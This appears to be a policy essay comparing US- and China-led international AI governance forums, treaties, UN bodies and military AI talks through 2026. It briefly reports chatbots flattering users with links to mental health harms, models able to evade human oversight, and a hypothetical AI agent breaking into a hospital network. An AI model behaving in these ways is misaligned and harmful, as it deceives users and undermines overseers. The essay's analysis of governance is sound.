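The United States and 34 other nations signed the second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which came out of the June summit. They call for regulation that encourages innovation, cooperation on energy, minerals and chips, and more private investment across borders. They will also explore exporting their AI technology jointly. The wording is noncommittal throughout, with phrases such as "express our desire" and "plan to". The text does not define "pro-innovation" regulation, so a government with strict AI laws could sign it without repealing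 any of them.

Neither text asks governments to test dangerous models, and neither mentions human rights or democracy, though the joint statement lists the rule of law among its "shared values". In both WAICO and the other new group, a country's political system therefore matters less than its willingness to cooperate, as Kazakhstan's place in both illustrates.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Its first funding call draws on money set aside under an American chip law and is expected to lead to three awards, worth at most $150 million. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize thought the funding was low for the initiative's ambitions but would probably grow.

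In November 2026 a smaller group went further on protecting technology. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain signed a declaration against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology, Combs reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed. Others may join later, but so far Washington has found many more partners for a statement about growth than for one about protecting technology.

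### The American case

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that day, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and asked leading AI countries to share information about new dangers.

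Trump returned to the subject on 19 November at the APEC summit China hosted in Shenzhen. He told other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he then opposed "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust" regulation. The first wording fits his September speech better and would reject international rules, while the second could also rule out strong national ones.

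Kratsios gave the fullest defence of the policy in a speech in New Delhi. He argued that countries have different needs, so AI governance "must be local". In his view, international rules aimed at speculative risks would strengthen established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also feared that governments would use safety as an excuse for centralized control, which could become tyrannical.

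Kratsios also offered developing countries help paying for American AI, through several American finance agencies and a new World Bank fund. A new branch of the Peace Corps, the American overseas volunteer programme, would send technical volunteers to help people use it. Partner countries' own AI companies could supply parts of the systems alongside American companies. He accepted that no country can build everything itself, and said that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best available technology.

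Parts of this case are strong. A large company can usually afford to comply with rules more easily than a start-up can. Many governments want help adopting AI, as their answers to the UN consultations showed. A hospital that needs a diagnostic tool may benefit more from a loan than from another declaration.

The argument for purely local governance is weaker for dangers that cross borders. If a company in one country releases a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers, hospitals everywhere are at risk, whatever their own governments' rules. Washington also wants international coordination when it suits American policy. In the Action Plan, the White House proposed pressing allies to match American export controls and suggested secondary tariffs on those that sold what American firms could not. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* criticizes the plan for treating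 partners mostly as potential customers or obstacles.

Reliability is another weakness. Kratsios promised countries that American companies would build AI infrastructure for them, and told them "it's yours". But after Washington restricted Anthropic's models that June, a country that owned its data centre could still worry about losing the best software running in it.

### China's claim, from Li to Xi

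China presented itself as the more cooperative power at WAIC in July 2025, the same month as the American Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO there and unveiled a plan that called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance. The Chinese plan did not name the United States or any other country, as Just Security notes, whereas the American plan had a section on countering Chinese influence.

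President Xi Jinping promoted WAICO later that year at the APEC summit, where Trump skipped the leaders' meeting. In July 2026, Xi himself gave the keynote speech at WAIC, the day after the signing ceremony. He presented WAICO as part of a fairer system of governance and said that AI should not undermine "the diversity of world civilizations". Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, observes that officials in Washington tend to dismiss such lines but are not their intended audience.

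According to Caixin Global (2026), Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia, and Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Thailand had not signed the agreement, but its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, also spoke, so China could attract leaders who were not ready to join.

Guterres praised China's open-source models at the conference. He also asked for mutually recognized governance standards on testing, risk and liability, grounded in international law. WAICO has not produced any such standards.

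### Did American withdrawal cause China's rise?

American withdrawal cannot explain why China began organizing international AI forums, because China started earlier. It announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, when the United States was preparing to attend the Bletchley summit. The initiative supported discussions within the UN about creating an international institution for AI. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) also lists a Chinese capacity-building plan from 2024. China's UN resolution and the first meeting of its Group of Friends came that same year, before Trump returned to office in January 2025.

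The weaker claim that the change in American policy reinforced China's diplomatic progress is more plausible. Li proposed WAICO six months after Trump's return, and 29 countries signed the treaty a year later. Basu makes this argument, but gives equal weight to China's growing AI capabilities and to its belief that developing countries would prefer its emphasis on development.

These causes are hard to separate by their timing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful free model in January 2025, the month Trump took office. DW reports that Nvidia's share price then fell by about 17%. China therefore had a more attractive product to offer just as the United States was losing interest in international forums.

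Countries' earlier exclusion from Western-led forums explains WAICO's membership better than anything the United States did after January 2025. Most of its members had little place in those forums even when the United States was enthusiastic about the forums. If American withdrawal had been the main reason countries joined WAICO, some governments that had relied on American-backed forums should have joined too. No OECD member has done so, and several American partners joined Pax Silica instead.

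American withdrawal probably helped China more inside the UN than elsewhere. In 2024 the United States sponsored its own UN resolution on AI, but by late 2025 its diplomats were arguing that the UN should not try to control AI at all. China now faces less American competition over the content of UN texts, though the EU and others still propose their own ideas.

Wong and Fedasiuk worry most that Chinese standards could spread along with cheap Chinese models, making foreign markets more expensive and difficult for American companies. American diplomats could resist this by taking part in standards bodies, but many users would still choose the Chinese models because they cost less.

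### How selective is China's multilateralism?

Critics of Beijing argue that it supports multilateral bodies mainly when it can steer them. In his May 2026 essay, Basu predicted that China would use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Coordinating before a UN meeting is ordinary diplomacy, and the EU does it regularly. Basu objects mainly to China's aim, which he believes is to make state control of technology more acceptable.

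China created WAICO outside the UN system, even though it calls the UN the main channel for AI governance and said in its 2023 Initiative that discussions about a new institution should take place there. China could reply that a UN body would have taken much longer to negotiate and that WAICO is open to all states. But working outside the UN also let China draft the agreement and secure the headquarters without the consent of governments that might object.

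Basu also wrote that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institution. That claim was out of date within two months, but his broader point still holds because joining WAICO does not commit a government to Beijing's views on state control.

Costigan also argues in DigiChina that China's description of itself as a developing country becomes harder to sustain as its economic power grows. She doubts that Beijing would put its promises of equality and cultural respect ahead of its political interests. Taiwan, for instance, is building a language model from its own government data, its ethnic minority languages and the traditional Chinese characters that the mainland no longer uses. The project fits Xi's stated wish to protect cultural diversity, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it.

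## Where both sides take part

China and the United States still take part in several of the same forums and have signed some of the same texts. Commentators often call this convergence, which can mean that two governments agree to the same text, belong to the same body, or change their practice in the same direction.

Signing a non-binding text requires very little of a government. Belonging to a body requires somewhat more, because the government has to send people to meetings, though it can also join in order to slow the body down. A change in practice is much harder to fake. If both governments made developers test models for the ability to help build biological weapons, companies in both countries would have to hire testers and sometimes delay a release, however badly the countries' leaders got on. But practices can also converge for commercial reasons, so a forum is not necessarily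 the cause.

### Who signed the summit texts

The table shows which of five major participants backed the main text from each AI summit. Seoul has two rows because leaders and ministers issued separate texts there.

| Text | United States | Britain | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders' declaration (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
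| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement (2025) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the EU backed all five. China's absence from the Seoul leaders' declaration means little, because that text came from just ten countries and the EU. Its absence from the ministers' text is more interesting. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement.

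The ministers promised to work out together when a model's risks count as "severe", for example because it can evade human oversight, and to develop joint guidelines for testing. At Bletchley, the participants had agreed to build their "respective" policies and to collaborate "as appropriate". China backed the Bletchley text, which left each country to set its own policy, but did not join the ministers' call for common thresholds. The Chinese government may prefer to decide for itself how dangerous a Chinese model is, though one case is not enough to establish this.

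In Paris, each side recognized some of the other's forums. China signed the AI Action Summit (2025) statement, which calls for AI that is "human rights based" and acknowledges the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima Process. France, Germany and Japan also signed the statement, which lists China's 2025 World AI Conference among the "next AI milestones."

European governments made the larger concession in New Delhi. The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration refers to "respecting national sovereignty" and does not mention human rights. The EU and Britain endorsed it, although both usually want texts on AI to include human rights.

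These signatures are a poor guide to policy. The United States refused to sign in Paris, largely out of hostility to regulation, then signed in New Delhi while still rejecting global governance of AI. China accepted the phrase "human rights" in Paris but has not started using it in its own declarations. Both governments appear to have judged each text by whether it was acceptable rather than whether they agreed with it.

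### Two resolutions at the UN

In 2024 China and the United States each led a resolution on AI in the UN General Assembly, and each co-sponsored the other's.

| | March 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Main subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Helping developing countries build AI capacity |
| Co-sponsors | More than 120, including China | Many, including the United States |
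| Adoption | Without a vote | By consensus |

The American resolution was the UN General Assembly's first on AI. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that it emphasized human rights in the design, development, deployment and use of AI. *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (DW, 2024) reports that China was among the 123 co-sponsors.

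China's resolution in the UN General Assembly, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), reaffirms the American one and reuses its phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". It also calls several times for respect for human rights. It uses both sides' preferred adjectives, "human-centric" for AI systems and "people-centred" for the information society.

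The word "sovereignty" does not appear in this resolution, although Basu describes it as connecting AI with national sovereignty. The closest equivalent is its repeated emphasis on developing countries' own needs, policies and priorities. The resolution includes only a weaker version of China's complaint about technology restrictions, stating a concern that actions "inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development. The United States could presumably accept this wording because it considers its export controls lawful.

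Bloomberg (2024) called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic" and part of a "tug of war" between the two powers. That seems right. Neither government wanted to be seen opposing safe AI or help for poor countries, and neither had to change anything at home. Still, each country's negotiators had found wording on rights and development that the other could support.

### A UN panel and a UN dialogue

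The best test of shared membership is the UN, which now has two bodies devoted to AI. Governments agreed to create them in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, sets out the details. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The first body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. China and the United States can therefore supply at most four members between them, although they have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant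 but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments how to respond.

The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its agenda covers safe AI, human rights and human oversight, which Western governments usually stress, along with capacity-building and open-source software, which China promotes. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so it can be published even if they largely disagree.

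Neither body may deal with military AI, and neither received a new budget. The UN has to support them from existing resources and voluntary contributions.

Both sides welcomed the result, but for different reasons. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the EU stressed the panel's scientific independence and the participation of groups outside government. The G77 and China stressed sovereignty, equity and capacity-building, and warned that their flexibility in the negotiations did not mean they had given up those priorities.

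### The vote on the panel's members

The consensus lasted less than six months. In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote in the Assembly on Secretary-General António Guterres's list of 40 experts. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not record a vote.

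The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and objected with "sovereignty in mind". Yet the United States had let the resolution creating both bodies pass without a vote the previous August. Either its position had hardened or it had not thought the resolution worth opposing, so the earlier consensus was weak evidence of American support.

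America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. Almost no country sided with Washington, so the vote did not split the Western-led and Chinese-led sides. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of a Russian member who, it said, helped manage a state-owned bank.

The panel's supporters also wanted different things from it. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain wanted the members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreements. The panel could do both, but with 40 part-time experts and one report a year, it would have to choose what to study first.

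### What the panel reported

The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Tanner and colleagues summarize findings that each side could use. The panel found that the gap between rich and poor countries comes from unequal influence over how AI develops as well as unequal access, which supports the argument for capacity-building. It also found that AI agents can take on rapidly growing software tasks while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind, a worry like the one that led to Bletchley.

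The panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. Governments can discuss this kind of harm together more easily because it does not depend on rivalry between China and the United States.

The report contains no policy recommendations. Its co-chairs thought recommendations would politicize the panel's work on evidence. That choice probably makes it easier for both sides to accept the findings, but it also leaves governments free to accept them and do nothing.

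The pace of AI progress is also a problem for annual reports. According to the panel, the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles about every four to seven months, which would mean a three- to eightfold increase between reports. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs on individual subjects in the meantime, which could help. One would cover how well different governance methods work.

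The agreement between the UN report and the International AI Safety Report is less impressive than agreement between two unconnected groups would be, because Bengio leads or co-leads both and they draw on much of the same research. But the General Assembly approved the UN panel's members, with both European and Chinese votes, and the International AI Safety Report has no such approval.

### Two days in Geneva

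The dialogue held its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part alongside companies, academics and civil society, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a first for an international AI forum. Discussions covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight.

Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, secure access to AI for developing countries and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. Two days left little time to develop these substantial ideas. If every member state had spoken for three minutes, the speeches alone would have taken nearly ten hours. The shortage of time helps explain why some observers found the discussion abstract.

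The United States sent a delegate five months after voting against the panel. Taking part let it argue for faster adoption of AI without accepting the UN's authority. Shared membership is useful because it keeps officials talking, but a member may still think the body should not exist.

### APEC's digital ministers

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) is a less contentious meeting place. Its members are "economies" and not necessarily states, so Taiwan is a member under the name Chinese Taipei. Taiwan has no realistic chance of joining WAICO. APEC also concentrates on trade and growth, which suits the current American approach to AI better than a UN discussion of global governance.

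China chaired APEC in 2026, and its industry ministry hosted a meeting of digital and AI ministers on 23 July. Tanner and colleagues list a joint ministerial statement as the expected outcome. A high-level dialogue and a forum on AI were due the next day, followed by workshops on AI literacy and industrial uses.

The United States belongs to APEC, where China, as host of the ministerial, had unusual influence over the agenda. That influence was temporary, and APEC works by consensus, so China could promote a subject but not impose a rule. The forum is better suited to comparing training programmes than to settling disputes over dangerous models or chips.

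### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments can deal with those disputes more directly in bilateral talks. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) explains that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The meeting made little progress, and the two governments then stopped engaging directly on AI safety for about two years.

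Talks resumed through a series of leaders' meetings in 2026:

| Date | Meeting | Reported result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump visits Beijing | Agreement to hold talks between the two governments |
| September | Trade talks in the United States | First round of the new AI dialogue |
| September | Xi visits Washington | A continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety |

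The two sides described the Beijing agreement differently. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman on the need to promote development and improve governance. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep "nonstate actors" from obtaining models, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's announcement gave no timetable. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that Washington had issued no similar statement.

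Bessent's aim would be hard to reconcile with Chinese policy. A terrorist group can download an open-weight model as easily as a university can, and China has made such models central to its diplomacy. A protocol that covered only theft would leave out many of China's best-known models, so a serious one would also have to cover when companies should withhold the weights of a dangerous model.

The September meetings produced more concrete results. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the first round took place as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that days later, during Xi's state visit, the governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round of talks in November. It is unclear whether that round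 took place.

The two sides used different names for the talks. The American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Xinhua's announcement, however, kept the usual term.

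An incident channel could be very useful. Suppose an AI agent belonging to a Chinese company broke into the network of an American hospital. A quick message from Beijing might persuade Washington that this was an accident and not a state attack. But the channel would help only if companies reported such incidents to their own government and the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident. The public announcements do not settle either point.

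Holding the first round inside trade talks carries some risk of repeating 2024. Trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, and Singer warns against "chips for safety", a deal in which Washington relaxes its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He wants narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks. The two sides could compare how they organize *red teams*, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, without revealing their prompts or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

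By November the leaders were friendlier. After they met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). But the main dispute, over AI chips and export controls, continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Analysts said new American chip restrictions were already straining the truce (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). These positions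 are compatible if Trump objects only to global rules, since a bilateral channel does not involve the UN.

The talks have produced a shared principle on military decisions, an agreement on minimum guardrails and a promised incident channel. No joint test or use of the channel is known. Some of the better evidence of changing practice comes from laboratories. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. That work began before the 2026 talks, so they cannot have caused it.

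Chinese companies are also becoming more cautious about openness, and some release models in stages. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize attributed this to commercial pressure. A company may delay publishing a model's weights because it wants to sell access first. The delay looks much like a safety precaution, but the company could drop it as soon as the market changes.

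### Agreement by vagueness

Critics can reasonably object that governments agree on UN texts about AI only because the texts are vague. The history of resolution 79/325 supports this objection. A July 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* would have had governments negotiate a declaration on priorities for AI governance, which companies and civil society could also endorse. The final resolution made consensus easier by replacing the negotiations with "consultations" and dropping the declaration. Governments need only try to agree on "common understandings".

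The same objection applies to the two 2024 resolutions. China and the United States could both support "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI because neither resolution set a test for it. If the Assembly had asked both countries to let foreign experts examine their most capable models, at least one of them would probably have refused.

Governments can benefit from shared evidence without having common rules. If officials in Beijing and Washington both accept that a certain kind of model can help an amateur attack a power grid, each government can respond under its own laws. One might require a licence, while the other might warn its electricity companies. Because both would be responding to the same danger, each would find it easier to understand why the other had acted.

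There is some evidence that this already happens. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that the risk categories in the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and influence how officials there track risks. California's law on reporting AI incidents also draws on the International AI Safety Report. Some of the same research influenced both China and California without their negotiating a common rule, which is a better example of convergence in practice than any of the signatures from New Delhi.

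It is also limited. Two regulators can use the same categories but tolerate different amounts of risk, so they may classify a failure identically while only one of them makes the company fix it. The same participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless China and the United States first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident. They also thought the two countries might adopt different standards for AI agents.

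The UN's contribution to that shared evidence is not yet permanent. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly may reconsider the mandates of the panel and the dialogue in the session that starts in September 2027. By then governments will have two full rounds of reports and meetings to judge, and the United States will have another chance to call a vote.

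## Military AI as a test case

Nearly all the forums compared so far, including WAICO and the UN's scientific panel and dialogue, deal only with civilian AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes a clear separation within the UN between military and civilian AI governance.

These forums mostly leave out military AI, probably for political rather than technical reasons, since a model that finds wheat fields in satellite photographs can also learn to find tanks. Governments rarely want outsiders examining their armed forces, and a dispute over weapons could delay an agreement on AI in hospitals. There are a few exceptions. China's 2023 Initiative calls for major countries to be prudent with military AI, and the Paris summit produced a separate declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons.

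There are two main sets of talks on military AI. One is about *autonomous weapons*, which, once activated, can find, select and attack targets without human intervention. The other covers wider military uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence, planning supplies or recommending targets to a commander. Neither the OECD nor WAICO has a significant role in either set of talks, so military AI is a good test of whether the division between Chinese-led and Western-led forums extends beyond those two organisations.

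### Three summits, three texts

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to widen a discussion that had focused on autonomous weapons, according to RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). REAIM counts as a Western-led forum because both founders are American allies, but China attended from the start.

The first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, drew about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that 57 states agreed on the summit's Call to Action, including the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

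The REAIM (2023) Call to Action was easy to endorse because it prohibits nothing. In it, governments promise to work to keep humans responsible for decisions and recognize that soldiers need to understand the AI systems they use. They also note that adopting AI too slowly could leave a country at a military disadvantage. Human rights experts complained at the time that the text did not deal with AI-guided drones, according to *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

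The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action with the support of 61 states, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The United States endorsed it and China did not. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that the organizers had not invited Russia after its invasion of Ukraine.

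The REAIM (2024) Blueprint was more specific than the Call to Action. It singled out uses including AI-enabled weapons and systems that support combat decisions. It also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. China objected mainly because of this provision, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

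The organizers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, when delegates from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 countries signed the declaration on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn. Others joined later, and an undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) names 45 countries, but not the United States or China.

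| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

The REAIM (2026) Pathways to Action is the most practical of the three texts. It encourages armed forces to keep records that investigators can check after an incident, test each system for the job it will do, and appoint an official to coordinate responsible use. It also suggests that governments consider ways to contact one another in a crisis, to avoid unintended escalation.

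China did not endorse the 2026 text even though it omits the nuclear clause. Either China had other objections or it no longer saw much benefit in signing. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) also notes that governments left out three of the five core recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

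Support was weaker at the summit in Spain, probably more because of the United States than because of the text, which was as voluntary as its predecessors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* argues that governments unsure of their future relations with the United States, and to a lesser extent China, find it hard to sign principles that the great powers might oppose. The United States and China also sent much smaller delegations to Spain than they had to Seoul. Nobody had announced a fourth summit by the time the meeting in Spain ended.

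### The American declaration

The United States had meanwhile started its own process, unveiling the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on the last day of the Hague summit. The European Leadership Network thinks this probably surprised the hosts. The South China Morning Post reported that 45 countries had joined by November 2023, including Britain, France, Japan and both founders of REAIM, but not China.

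The declaration contains ten measures. Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base, summarizes the main ones. Armed forces should:

- give each AI system an explicit, well-defined use
- make it possible to audit the system
- test it throughout its working life
- make sure it can detect and avoid unintended behaviour
- have senior officials review the uses with the most serious consequences

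These are sensible engineering and management practices, but each government applies them to itself. If a navy installed an AI system to shoot down incoming missiles, the declaration would call for testing and a senior review, but no foreign inspector would check whether they had happened.

The declaration had more follow-up than most voluntary texts. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene, who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks explain that the United States intended it to start a regular dialogue. By the first full meeting, in March 2024, it had 54 endorsers, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Participants planned three working groups, led by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

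The United States and Bahrain were to lead the group on assurance, which means establishing that systems work as intended. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) notes that the meeting's agenda drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach. This let other countries draw on more than a decade of American experience, but it made the process dependent on American interest.

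That interest ended with the change of president. The full group was due to meet again in 2025, but Just Security reports that the process stopped that year. In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that called for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and allowed "any lawful use" of AI. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum in June with one directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The 54 governments may still follow the ten measures at home, but they no longer have the forum where they shared their experiences.

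### What China has proposed

China has published positions on military AI but has no known forum comparable to REAIM. In December 2021, it submitted a paper on military AI to a UN weapons conference in Geneva. In the paper, China urged governments not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage, and to keep weapons under human control and in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war.

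A second Chinese paper, from 2022, divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The unacceptable ones are lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to do things beyond what people expect. Most readers take this to mean that a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable.

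A drone that searches a valley and attacks whatever it identifies as a tank, with no human approving each strike, would fall outside the "unacceptable" category under this definition if its operators could recall it. Few commanders would want a weapon they could neither stop nor aim, so China would give up little by banning the unacceptable category.

Under China's approach, weapons that are not banned must still comply with the laws of war. Many other governments also favour two tiers, with a ban on weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrictions on the rest. The main dispute is over how many weapons to ban, and China's definition would cover very few.

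China prefers to discuss military AI at the UN, and recommended doing so even while signing the Call to Action in The Hague. One good reason is that a summit host can leave countries out, as South Korea did with Russia. Bruun and colleagues report that some governments also told the UN Secretary-General in 2025 that initiatives outside the UN could cause fragmentation and weaken more inclusive efforts. China also has a self-interested reason, which is that the main UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so it can block anything it dislikes there.

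### The nuclear understanding

In November 2024, two months after China turned down the Seoul text, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi's affirmation looks inconsistent with China's objection to the nuclear clause in the Seoul text.

One possible explanation is that the two promises differ in scope. The Seoul clause also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision, which could include using AI to search satellite data for signs of a missile launch. The Lima understanding covered only the decision itself, so China could accept it without discussing the systems that would warn its leaders of an attack. China may also have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington rather than in a text drafted by American allies.

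The nuclear understanding is not legally binding, and neither government can easily verify the other's compliance, but the principle has survived. Trump and Xi's Shenzhen agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions is broader than the nuclear understanding but no easier to verify.

Neither country has been willing to develop the principle at the UN. In October 2025 Mexico introduced a General Assembly resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and communications systems. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. RSIS also argues that the 2026 REAIM text omitted a nuclear clause because these states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. But Britain, France and the United States had accepted the Seoul clause, so at least some nuclear powers will accept a condition if it is voluntary and the wording suits them.

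### The votes in New York

The General Assembly also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI more generally in December 2025. Bruun and colleagues give the results:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |

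The United States had supported the previous year's versions of both resolutions. According to Just Security, it now complained that the one on military AI risked creating a "global governance regime" over the technology and American "warfighters". The resolution did much less than that, scheduling three days of informal discussion in Geneva for June 2026.

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both the resolution on military AI and its 2024 predecessor. They thereby brought REAIM's subject to the UN, the venue China prefers, and China did not oppose them. But only 31 states sent the Secretary-General their views on military AI in 2025, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons a year earlier.

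### A long night in Geneva

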